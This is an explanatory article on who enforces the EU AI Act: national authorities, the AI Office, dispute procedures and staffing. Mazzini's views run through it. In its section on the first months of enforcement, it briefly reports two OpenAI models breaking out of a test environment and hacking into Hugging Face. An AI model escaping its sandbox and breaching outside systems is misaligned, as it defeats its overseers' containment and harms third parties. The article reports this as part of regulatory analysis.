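# Gabriele Mazzini on who enforces the EU AI Act and whether they are ready

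## Who enforces the AI Act, and what part did Mazzini have in the design?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices and sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include those for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products. National authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since 27 July 2026, when an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered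 into force, the Commission has also been solely responsible for enforcing the rules on some AI systems.

Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting of the proposal that became the Act. A lawyer qualified in Italy and New York, he first worked for the EU in 2001, left for the United States in 2009 and, according to IESE Insight, returned in 2017 to work on policy for emerging technologies. He joined the Commission that August, co-wrote its February 2020 White Paper on AI, and left in July 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force. According to the notes for SHIFT's *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2025), a podcast episode first released in 2024, he left because of concerns about the Act's implementation and its effect on European competitiveness. He has since been a research affiliate at MIT and a speaker and adviser on AI regulation. Euroconf's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a biography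 from his last months as an official, dates his MIT fellowship from January 2024, so a source that gives him an MIT title may date from before he left the Commission.

Mazzini's authorship is limited to the Commission's draft of April 2021. Under EU procedure, the Commission proposes a law, then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on an identical text. In *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector*, written while Mazzini was an official, Mazzini and Bagni (2023) describe the Commission's role in the final negotiations as technical support without a say in the decision. The OECD's biography, *Gabriele Mazzini*, names him as the principal adviser in those talks. He was therefore present when Parliament and the Council changed the enforcement structure.

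### The product-safety model

The 2023 paper is about credit scoring by banks, but it also explains where the Act's design came from. The Commission followed the New Legislative Framework, the EU's usual template for product law, which already governed goods such as medical devices. Under this template, the legislator writes general requirements, and technical standards fill in the detail. The manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements, sometimes with an outside assessor, and affixes the CE mark, which allows the product to be sold throughout the EU. Public authorities mostly step in later.

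Mazzini and Bagni also divide the control of high-risk AI into conformity assessment before a system reaches the market and surveillance afterwards. The draft adopted the surveillance system of an existing law, the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019. Each member state would designate authorities to investigate breaches, order corrections and impose sanctions.

Mazzini put it more bluntly after leaving. *EU AI Act* (2025), his slides for a talk at digitalswitzerland on 22 August 2025, calls the proposal "99% product legislation", with some simple rules on prohibited and limited-risk AI added. The percentage is rhetorical, not a count of articles, but it agrees with the 2023 paper, where high-risk systems take up the largest share of the Act. The slides also list his original aims, which were to build on existing structures, keep the number of regulated uses small, and keep future implementation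 work in mind.

In banking, the 2021 draft built on existing structures. Article 63(4) gave the surveillance of banks' AI systems to the authorities that already supervised financial services. The European Central Bank (ECB) objected that its mandate would prevent it from taking that role, and the Council excluded it. The arrangement otherwise survives in Article 74 of the Act. National financial supervisors oversee AI that regulated institutions use in direct connection with their financial services, and those that supervise banks should report anything of prudential interest to the ECB.

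Under this template, no public authority licenses a typical high-risk system before it goes on sale, so inspectors will usually first examine it when its decisions are already affecting people.

### A recruitment tool from design to fine

Under the AI Act, a company that develops software to sort CVs and rank applicants, and sells it under its own name, is a provider. An employer that uses the software is a deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. The high-risk requirements will apply to such software from 2 December 2027, after the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026.

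The provider must first build the tool to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for the employer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For a CV tool, the data rules may be the hardest to meet, since training data based on past hiring decisions can reflect old prejudices. Article 10 requires the provider to look for such biases. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets the provider process sensitive personal data for that purpose where strictly necessary.

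The provider then carries out the conformity assessment itself, without any outside party. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

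The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It adds the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the tool digitally, and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, sets out these steps in Articles 47 to 49. The tool can now go on sale throughout the EU.

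After the sale, the provider must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents, including deaths, damage to property, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. If the tool continues to learn in use, the resulting changes are exempt only if the provider specified them in advance in its documentation.

At this stage the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems already on the market, can inspect the tool. A complaint from a rejected applicant under Article 85 may prompt an inspection. The authority has a right to the documentation and to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing, by remote access if necessary. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted tests and audits on the other material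 or found them insufficient. If the authority cannot obtain information about a general-purpose model from another company that the tool runs on, it can ask the Commission, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. A national equality body can also obtain documents about the tool through the market surveillance authority.

If the inspection shows that the tool marks down applicants for reasons its documentation does not disclose, the authority can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, which may mean disabling copies that employers already use. The authority can also fine the provider. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fines as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. In each case, the higher figure is the limit for large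 companies and the lower one for smaller firms. Member states write the detailed penalty rules, which may include warnings. If the provider also developed the general-purpose model the tool runs on, the Commission now takes the national authority's place.

### Where a notified body comes in

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to carry out conformity assessments. A second kind of national authority, the notifying authority, vets and approves applicants, monitors them afterwards and informs the Commission and the other member states of each approval.

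No notified body assesses the recruitment tool. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and providers in seven of them assess themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Those seven include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The eighth is biometrics, which covers remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Even there, a provider that has applied European harmonised standards in full may choose self-assessment. It must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part, or if neither the standards nor the Commission's substitute for them, known as common specifications, exist. Late standards therefore mean more work for notified bodies. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

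The other route is through product law. AI used as a safety component of a medical device, for instance, goes through the assessment required by device legislation, which then includes the AI requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, lets notified bodies already working under such laws assess AI too, provided their competence and independence have been checked. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Under the regulation, a product does not need an outside assessor merely because it contains high-risk AI.

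The same regulation introduced a list of codes that limits each body to what it is competent to assess. For example, a body that wants to certify emotion recognition from video would need both the code for emotion recognition and the code for systems that process images and video. When the Commission supervises a system that requires outside assessment, it is responsible for the assessment and must have a notified body carry it out.

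Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend third-party assessment to the other seven areas, which now use self-assessment. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. In an emergency, a market surveillance authority may let a system onto its national market before the assessment is complete, for instance to protect life or public security. The Commission and other member states then have 15 days to object.

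Mazzini has published no known judgement on notified bodies. The 2023 paper describes conformity assessment but does not compare the merits of outside assessors and self-assessment, and the 2025 slides do not mention notified bodies. It is unclear whether he considers seven self-assessed areas out of eight too many or about right.

### From the 2021 draft to the 2024 law

The Commission's draft gave enforcement to national authorities and proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board to bring them together. The final law kept both and added three EU bodies: the AI Office, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. Mazzini associates the change with Parliament's June 2023 position, which he notes included "more articulated governance" and the regulation of foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models. He counts the added structure among the law's complications.

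The AI Office is less separate from the Commission than its name suggests. The Commission set it up by a decision of January 2024, before the Act was law, and Article 3 treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the enforcement system a hybrid model and notes that the Board's tasks are limited to advice and coordination. The table uses the Act's numbering in force since July 2026. The Omnibus rewrote much of Article 75 and inserted Articles 75a to 75d, but it did not change the provisions on the Board, the forum and the panel (Articles 65 to 68) or on the supervision of models (Articles 88 to 94).

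| Body | Members | Main powers | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | National regulator; a country may have several | Inspects systems on the market, orders corrections and withdrawals, imposes fines | 70, 74, 79–83, 99 |
| Notifying authority | National authority | Vets, designates and monitors notified bodies | 28–30, 70 |
| Notified body | Independent assessment organisation | Assesses some high-risk systems before sale; issues or refuses certificates | 31, 43–45 |
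| AI Office | Commission staff | Supervises general-purpose models and, since July 2026, certain AI systems | 64, 75–75d, 88–94, 101 |
| AI Board | One representative per member state; the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor observe | Advises and coordinates; cannot inspect or fine | 65–66 |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts whom the Commission selects | Advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities; issues alerts about risky models | 68–69, 90 |
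| Advisory forum | Industry, start-ups, civil society and academia | Gives technical advice to the Board and the Commission | 67 |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | The EU's own data protection authority | Acts as market surveillance authority for EU institutions | 74(9) |

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. The 2021 draft had no rules for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a week before the Council settled its position, and negotiators added the rules on models in the talks that followed. The legislators wrote in recital 162 of the Act that they chose Brussels to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. Another argument is practical, since a handful of companies supply models that go into products in every member state, and 27 national regulators would otherwise each have to examine the same model.

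The product-safety template also fits general-purpose models badly. It tests a system against its provider's intended purpose, as with the CV tool, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against. Mazzini describes the move from regulating applications to regulating models as a departure from the original plan, but he does not say there who should supervise the models.

The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began. 高 (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the Commission can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and fine the provider under Article 101. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also restrict a model's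 access to the market, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission has opened a complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model and a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

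## Did Mazzini expect national authorities to apply the law differently?

Mazzini saw a risk that national authorities would apply the law differently, but he thought the system could contain it. In *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, Samila asked him how the EU would ensure consistent enforcement in such different countries. They spoke on 21 June and 1 July 2024, in Mazzini's last weeks as a Commission official. Mazzini answered that the member states are the main enforcers of EU law, with some exceptions, and that some authorities "may be more or less rigid" than others. But he said that market surveillance authorities meet regularly to exchange practices and typically align their enforcement. Where they conflict, he said, "the Commission can step in and decide for everybody."

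The Act was not yet in force, so Mazzini was forecasting from how the EU already polices other products. The meetings he mentioned do take place. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes the EU Product Compliance Network, where representatives of every member state agree on priorities and share test methods and results. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authorities for AI also meet under the AI Board. But the Board can only advise, so a country that disagrees with the others can carry on as before unless the Commission requires uniformity.

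### How the Commission settles a dispute

Articles 79 and 81 of the Act set out the procedure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date on its page *Article 79*. Suppose that in 2028, once the high-risk rules apply, a Finnish company sells a CV-ranking tool to employers in Finland and Italy, and Italy's authority suspects that the tool marks down older applicants.

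Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check it against all the Act's requirements. Because discrimination affects fundamental rights, the Italian authority must also involve the national bodies that protect them. On 1 March it finds a breach and orders the company to correct the tool. It can allow at most 15 working days, which gives the company until 22 March. The breach extends beyond Italy, so the authority also informs the Commission and the other member states.

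If the company obeys, it must correct the tool everywhere in the EU. The Italian order then protects Finnish applicants too, and no dispute arises.

If the company refuses, Italy provisionally bans the tool from its own market. On 3 April it notifies the Commission and the other member states of the breach, the risk and the company's arguments. If neither the Commission nor any other authority objects within three months, by 3 July, the ban counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the tool in their countries too.

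Suppose that Finland's authority has examined the same tool, considers it compliant, and objects on 20 June. Under the European Commission's *Article 81*, the Commission must consult the Italian authority and the company, evaluate the ban, and decide within six months of Italy's notification, so by 3 October. Every member state must restrict the tool if the Commission finds the ban justified, and Italy must lift the ban if the Commission finds it unjustified. The Commission can also open a case without an objection from a member state if it considers a ban contrary to EU law.

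The deadline for a ruling is seven months after the Italian order, and the Act sets no time limit for the investigation before the order. Until the ruling, the tool is off the market in Italy but still on sale in Finland. Cases about banned practices move faster, with 30 days for objections and 60 for the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, AI in products such as medical devices instead stays under the procedures of existing product law where those give equivalent protection.

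For a conflict like this one, Mazzini's answer is correct. The Commission's ruling binds all 27 countries.

However, the procedure cannot start until an authority has restricted a tool. If the Italian authority never examines the tool, wrongly clears it, or accepts a weak correction from the company, it has no ban to notify and Finland has nothing to object to.

Other countries can partly make up for this. Any authority can act on its own market, so Finland could ban the tool at home, and if the ban stood, Italy would have to follow. But that only works for systems on sale in more than one country. If a tool screens only Italian CVs, or a police force uses a face recognition system that nobody else has bought, foreign authorities can't act because the system isn't on their markets. Article 74 also lets authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations, but only into categories of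 high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states.

Mazzini's phrase "more or less rigid" covers both strict and lenient authorities. The Commission can overrule an authority that is too strict, or extend a justified ban to the whole EU. Articles 79 and 81 give it no comparable power over an authority that does too little.

### Banks and their supervisors

Mazzini had examined one case of divided enforcement in detail before the interview. In their 2023 paper on credit scoring, Mazzini and Bagni explain why the Commission's draft had financial supervisors police AI in their sector. The aim was to keep the AI rules coherent with the financial rules banks already followed. Banks could also meet some AI duties through existing procedures. For example, complying with the governance rules in banking law would count as having the quality management system the AI Act requires.

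The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, declined this role in December 2021. It also asked the legislators to separate checks before a system enters use from surveillance afterwards. The Council agreed, and made clear that the provider is responsible for the earlier checks and that only the later surveillance can become part of ordinary banking supervision.

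Mazzini and Bagni report that Parliament largely kept the draft's references to banking law. Like the Council, it added some insurance systems to the high-risk list, and it removed an exemption for small firms that build credit-scoring systems for their own use. None of the changes they report concerns the ECB's role.

This arrangement benefits from existing expertise. Novelli and colleagues point out that banks have used machine learning for decades, and that their supervisors have had substantial experience testing such models since at least the 2008 financial crisis. A new AI regulator would have to build that knowledge from nothing.

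Dividing enforcement among different authorities makes it less uniform. When a regulated bank scores loan applicants, its financial supervisor checks the system. When a lender outside EU financial law does the same, a different authority is responsible, and it may interpret the same requirement differently. Article 74 also lets a member state choose another authority for banks, provided it ensures coordination, so a bank active in two countries may deal with two kinds of regulator. The ECB could have applied one interpretation to large banks across the euro area, which no national supervisor can do.

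Mazzini and Bagni noticed part of this problem. EU law has several definitions of a "financial institution", and they suggested further guidance on which firms the special rules cover, so that firms using similar systems would be treated equally. By November 2023, then, Mazzini had acknowledged in print, while he was an official, that the sector approach could produce uneven results. But he and Bagni discussed unclear boundaries between sectors, not differences between countries.

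### Countries without an authority

Mazzini's safeguards also depend on every country having an authority. The member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate one. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that a week before the deadline, 13 of them had not announced their choices and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. The study attributes the delays to disputes over which body should get the powers (as in France), slow legislation (as in Luxembourg), and political events (such as Germany's early election).

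According to the Future of Life Institute, nine member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 17 June 2026. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither.

The figure of nine may be too high. It includes Denmark because a Danish law in force since August 2025 names three market surveillance authorities. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a 6 August report in the Danish newspaper B.T., stated that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and lacked a route for complaints. In March 2026, Marcelin counted only eight entries on the Commission's list of national contact points, and the Commission marked three of them as awaiting a final national decision.

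In a country with no market surveillance authority, nobody can ban a system under Article 79 or object to another country's ban. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a member state that fails to designate an authority.

Countries that have chosen their regulators have organised them very differently. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, who polices the market, approves the notified bodies and acts as the national contact point. Ireland made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities and planned a National AI Office to coordinate them. A company in Cyprus deals with one office and one reading of the law, but that office has to judge everything from exam software to border control. Ireland's bodies know their own sectors, but they can disagree with each other as well as with regulators in other countries.

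Most countries are closer to the Irish model. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found that 67% of 30 European countries spread enforcement over several bodies and 26.7% concentrate it in one main body. The sample includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Some classifications are debatable. For instance, the Netherlands counts as centralised, although a Dutch draft law of April 2026 proposes ten sectoral authorities.

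### Garicano's objection and Novelli's proposals

The economist Luis Garicano considers this structure a basic fault of the Act. In his autumn 2025 essay for Silicon Continent, *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he describes a "byzantine system" of four EU bodies and 27 national market surveillance authorities, with more in some federal countries, plus the notifying authorities. The essay quotes Mazzini at length on other faults of the law, but the complaint about the number of enforcers is Garicano's own.

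There are certainly more than 27 national bodies, since Ireland's 15, the ten in the Dutch draft and the 12 to 14 that a Latvian government report suggests already add up to at least 37. Federalism is a poor explanation for the high number, because Ireland is not a federation, while Germany's draft law gives the main role to a single federal agency. The four EU bodies add less to the problem than Garicano implies, because only the AI Office enforces anything.

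Mazzini would presumably answer Garicano that many enforcers can still apply the law consistently if they meet and the Commission settles their conflicts. That holds for open conflicts. But in a footnote, Garicano passes on a lawyer friend's suggestion, which he treats as unproven, that some countries might protect their AI companies by "basically neutering the authorities". If a country did so, its authority would take no action, and the Commission would have nothing to rule on under Articles 79 and 81.

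Novelli and colleagues, writing in September 2024, compare the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, a board of national regulators can settle disputes with binding decisions. That power became important when other regulators disagreed with the Irish authority, which oversees many large technology companies. The AI Board has no such power, and they fear that some countries will interpret the AI Act in their own way. They are especially concerned about the limits on remote biometric identification in countries where democracy is weakening.

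The comparison weakens Mazzini's answer less than it first seems to, because under the AI Act the Commission makes the binding decision instead of the Board, and no country has to wait for the regulator in the company's home state. The biometric example is still a hard case for him, because when a government misuses face recognition on its own streets, its regulator is unlikely to stop it, and no other country's market is affected.

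Novelli and colleagues propose strengthening the EU Product Compliance Network, partly because countries will give their authorities unequal resources. Mazzini relied on the same kind of cooperation, so he and they differ mainly over whether it is already strong enough. They also propose an AI Coordination Hub where all the regulators concerned with AI would make decisions together, citing the Italian data protection authority's suspension of ChatGPT, a step no other EU data protection authority took. A hub could deal with such overlaps between AI and privacy regulators, which Articles 79 and 81 do not cover. It could make a passive regulator act only if it had the power to do so.

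### What moved to the AI Office in 2026

The EU chose a more direct remedy for some systems by giving them a single enforcer. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The Digital Omnibus made that power exclusive. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital laws, dates the change to 2 August 2026.

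According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone now supervises the providers of two kinds of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group. The second is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category the Digital Services Act reserves for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

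National authorities keep responsibility for several kinds of system even if one company built both the system and the model: AI in regulated products, AI for critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* says national authorities should keep these cases because their sectors have specialised supervision. The arrangement for financial institutions that Mazzini described in 2023 therefore survived.

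| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| CV tool that a software firm builds on another company's model | National authority |
| CV tool that a model developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| CV tool that forms part of a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Credit scoring that a bank builds on its own general-purpose model | National financial supervisor, unless the country has chosen another authority |
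| Medical device with AI that the model's developer built | National authority for medical devices |

A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. Articles 79 and 81 put no such duty on national authorities. Requests to the Office must go through the country's contact point, but in March 2026 the Commission's list still lacked one for most member states.

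The Commission proposed the transfer in November 2025. Mazzini's 2024 interview and August 2025 slides predate the proposal, so they don't show whether he supports it.

The transfer removes differences between countries only in how providers are treated. Employers that use a CV tool remain under their national authority, unless they belong to the same group as the tool's provider. Authorities in two countries could therefore reach different conclusions about whether employers using the same tool in the same way are supervising it properly.

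## Does Mazzini think the regulators can do the job?

Mazzini doubts that the regulators have enough people and knowledge to enforce the Act well, but he has not predicted that they will fail. He set out his reasons most fully after leaving the Commission, in an interview that the events organiser Aurora Live published on 26 November 2024.

Mazzini argued that AI companies know more about the technology than the authorities do, so they should suggest sensible ways to apply unclear rules. But a regulator that relies only on the companies can no longer judge independently, so it needs its own technical experts. He admitted that this had not been obvious at the Commission, especially early on. In an undated interview with EY, also given after his departure, he said that policymakers have no innate knowledge of new technology and must be able to filter what they hear.

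Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot carry out cyberattacks because it failed to do so in the company's tests. An official has to work out whether the tests were hard enough, whether the model had the tools a real attacker would give it, and how many attempts it got. An official without technical training can only rely on the company's conclusion.

Such experts are scarce. Mazzini worried that companies would spend money they needed for engineers on compliance, and that authorities would face a similar strain because they too must acquire technical skills. He advised other countries considering an AI law to plan enforcement from the start, not after agreeing on the text. He said a law needs staff, skills, funding and structures. According to Mazzini, the EU's own administrations began setting up enforcement structures after the Act was published, although the Commission had created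 the AI Office some months earlier.

### More than 70 follow-up tasks

The legislators also left the Commission a great deal to finish. Mazzini spoke of about 70 follow-up items in November 2024, and in his August 2025 slides he counted more than 70, to be done by the Commission or under its oversight. Member states have additional work of their own.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release of 30 July, lists which guidelines were final and which were still drafts. Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, gives the date of one of the main implementing acts. The table combines these two sources with Mazzini's count.

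| Instrument | Mazzini's count | What it does | Example and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | 12 powers | Changes or adds to parts of the law; Parliament or the Council can block it | Requiring outside assessment for more high-risk uses: not used so far |
| Implementing act | 12 powers | Sets uniform rules for applying the law, with a committee of member states voting on the draft | Procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models: adopted 20 July 2026 |
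| Guidelines | 9 | Explain how the Commission reads the law, without binding the courts | Prohibited practices: final. Transparency and high-risk classification: drafts on 30 July 2026 |
| Template | 5 | Gives companies or public bodies a standard form | Summary of a model's training content: final |

These four rows add up to 38. The remaining tasks include harmonised standards and codes of practice. The total somewhat overstates the compulsory work, because the Commission can leave some of its powers unused for years. But single items can be very large. The five documents that Mazzini lists as finished by August 2025 run to at least 246 pages, compared with 144 for the Act itself.

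Some of the work came very late for the companies concerned. The Commission adopted the procedure for enforcing the model rules 13 days before its enforcement powers began. Its transparency guidelines were still a draft three days before the transparency rules applied. The original Act had required the high-risk classification guidelines by 2 February 2026.

### Codes of practice and extra bodies

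In his slides, Mazzini calls the rules on general-purpose models vague and complains that they leave "essential details" to codes of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm, to assess and reduce that risk, and the code's chapter on safety and security explains how.

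*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code. Meta has not signed. The AI Office can check OpenAI's practices against the code, but it must judge Meta's against the general wording of the Act, which takes more expertise. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information.

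Mazzini's own draft also left details to others, relying on harmonised standards to fill in the high-risk requirements. But the law itself settles more for high-risk systems. It has eight articles on what they must achieve, and only one on the special duties for models with systemic risk. The best defence of the code is that its drafters can revise it without new legislation, which is useful for a technology that Mazzini describes as fast-evolving.

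He also complains that the negotiations made governance more complex, in Brussels and in the member states. Yet some of the added bodies supply the independent knowledge he asks for. The scientific panel, for example, has 60 experts. Their alerts can lead the AI Office to evaluate a model, and the Office can appoint them to do the evaluation. This gives the Office access to specialists without hiring them permanently.

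The advisory forum regularly informs outsiders about the AI Office's work. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the forum met for the second time on 16 November 2026. Members elected one co-chair from a civil society group and one from a company, and the AI Office briefed them on its enforcement activities.

These bodies only partly address Mazzini's concern. He asked for expertise inside the regulator, and outside advisers cannot follow a company from month to month as staff can. The bodies also started late, and the panel first met around two years after the Act entered into force. The AI Office has to support the AI Board and help set up the advisory bodies, which takes time from its other work.

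### The staff of the AI Office

According to Bonini (2024), the Commission planned in May 2024 for an AI Office of 140 people. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed more than 125 staff in May 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen later told a Polish member of the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

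At the end of July 2026, a Commission official gave Soares more exact figures: 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The other half of the Office works mainly on research, innovation and the use of AI in areas such as health. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

The Office has therefore reached roughly the size planned in 2024, but its tasks have grown. It now supervises the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus transferred to it, as well as general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment also lets the Office inspect companies on site, accept binding commitments from them, and impose fines and periodic penalty payments.

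The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. Parliament gave final approval to the EU's 2027 budget in November 2026, but it is unclear whether the budget includes them. Even if all 38 went to safety and compliance, those units would have 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervising models by 2030, and the German MEP Axel Voss called in December 2024 for at least 200 in the two units.

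Hiring has been difficult, which fits Mazzini's remarks about scarce skills. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only in July 2026.

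The way the EU hires also contributes to the AI Office's staff shortage, and the EU could change some of its hiring rules. The AI Office must hire EU citizens, faces pressure to balance nationalities, and takes months to recruit. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can hire people of nearly any nationality and pay more than normal civil service rates. By August 2025 it had about 250 employees, some 90 of them in technical roles.

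### The first months of enforcement

An early test came in July 2026, shortly before the Office's powers over models took effect. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times analysis that it is unclear whether the Act covers the case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. More staff would not settle whether the Act applies.

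The Office did act quickly once it could. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk told Jahangir (2026), in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among the recipients. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

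Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like. It is too early to settle the matter. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in the first year. The Office needs few people to send a request, but it will need most of its experts to judge whether the answers are true and complete.

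### Sandboxes as a test of capacity

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. The authority advises the company and at the end writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. If the company follows the plan and the advice in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaches of the Act during the programme, though the company remains liable for any damage.

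Running a sandbox takes more expertise than waiting for complaints. For the CV-ranking tool, the authority would need someone who could examine the training data with the developers and tell them whether their test for bias was good enough.

In spring 2025 Mazzini discussed sandboxes with the venture capital firm Brighteye, and Spence wrote up Mazzini's answers in the first person in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*. Mazzini called sandboxes promising in theory but wondered whether regulators would have the capacity to offer meaningful support. He also asked whether companies would put in the time, since working with an authority might slow them down at first, and whether the firms that most needed a sandbox would get into one.

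His questions are still open. The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies. That could improve access, but it would give the Office another demanding job.

The Commission has been more confident than Mazzini. In *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the French MEP Mathilde Androuët (2024) asked on 17 September 2024 whether it shared his doubts. She cited a Bloomberg column of 1 August that quoted him as saying "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high". No reply to her has been found, but Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, answered a similar question for the Commission. She said that the main duties apply to only a few systems,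 that many providers can assess themselves, and that sandboxes would help small firms reach the market.

That reply concerns the burden on companies, and says little about whether the authorities can cope. Self-assessment even increases the need for capable inspectors.

Mazzini's podcast interviews from the TEDAI conference in Vienna add little on this point. The notes for SHIFT do not specify the concerns that led him to leave. The title of Trending Topics' *AI Act Architect* quotes him as calling what is in place "way more than enough", which seems to refer to the amount of regulation.

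### Fewer uses and governance in steps

Mazzini told Brighteye that he would now recommend regulating AI sector by sector. He said the EU could have begun with a very limited set of clear high-risk uses while it built a working governance system step by step, testing and refining ideas. He would also have exempted small companies, such as those below a certain turnover, from some duties. The sector-by-sector approach differs from his own 2021 draft, which covered all sectors at once, although that draft also aimed for a short list of high-risk uses.

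This would have reduced the capacity problem. If the EU had started with recruitment and credit scoring, for example, the authorities would have needed specialists in two fields, and financial supervisors already had some of them. The Commission could have written guidance for those uses first and corrected its mistakes before moving on to policing or education. The Act phases in its duties, but legislators fixed nearly all of them in 2024. The Commission can use what inspectors learn in the early stages to change later rules only where it has the power to adjust them. Otherwise, legislators would have to amend the law.

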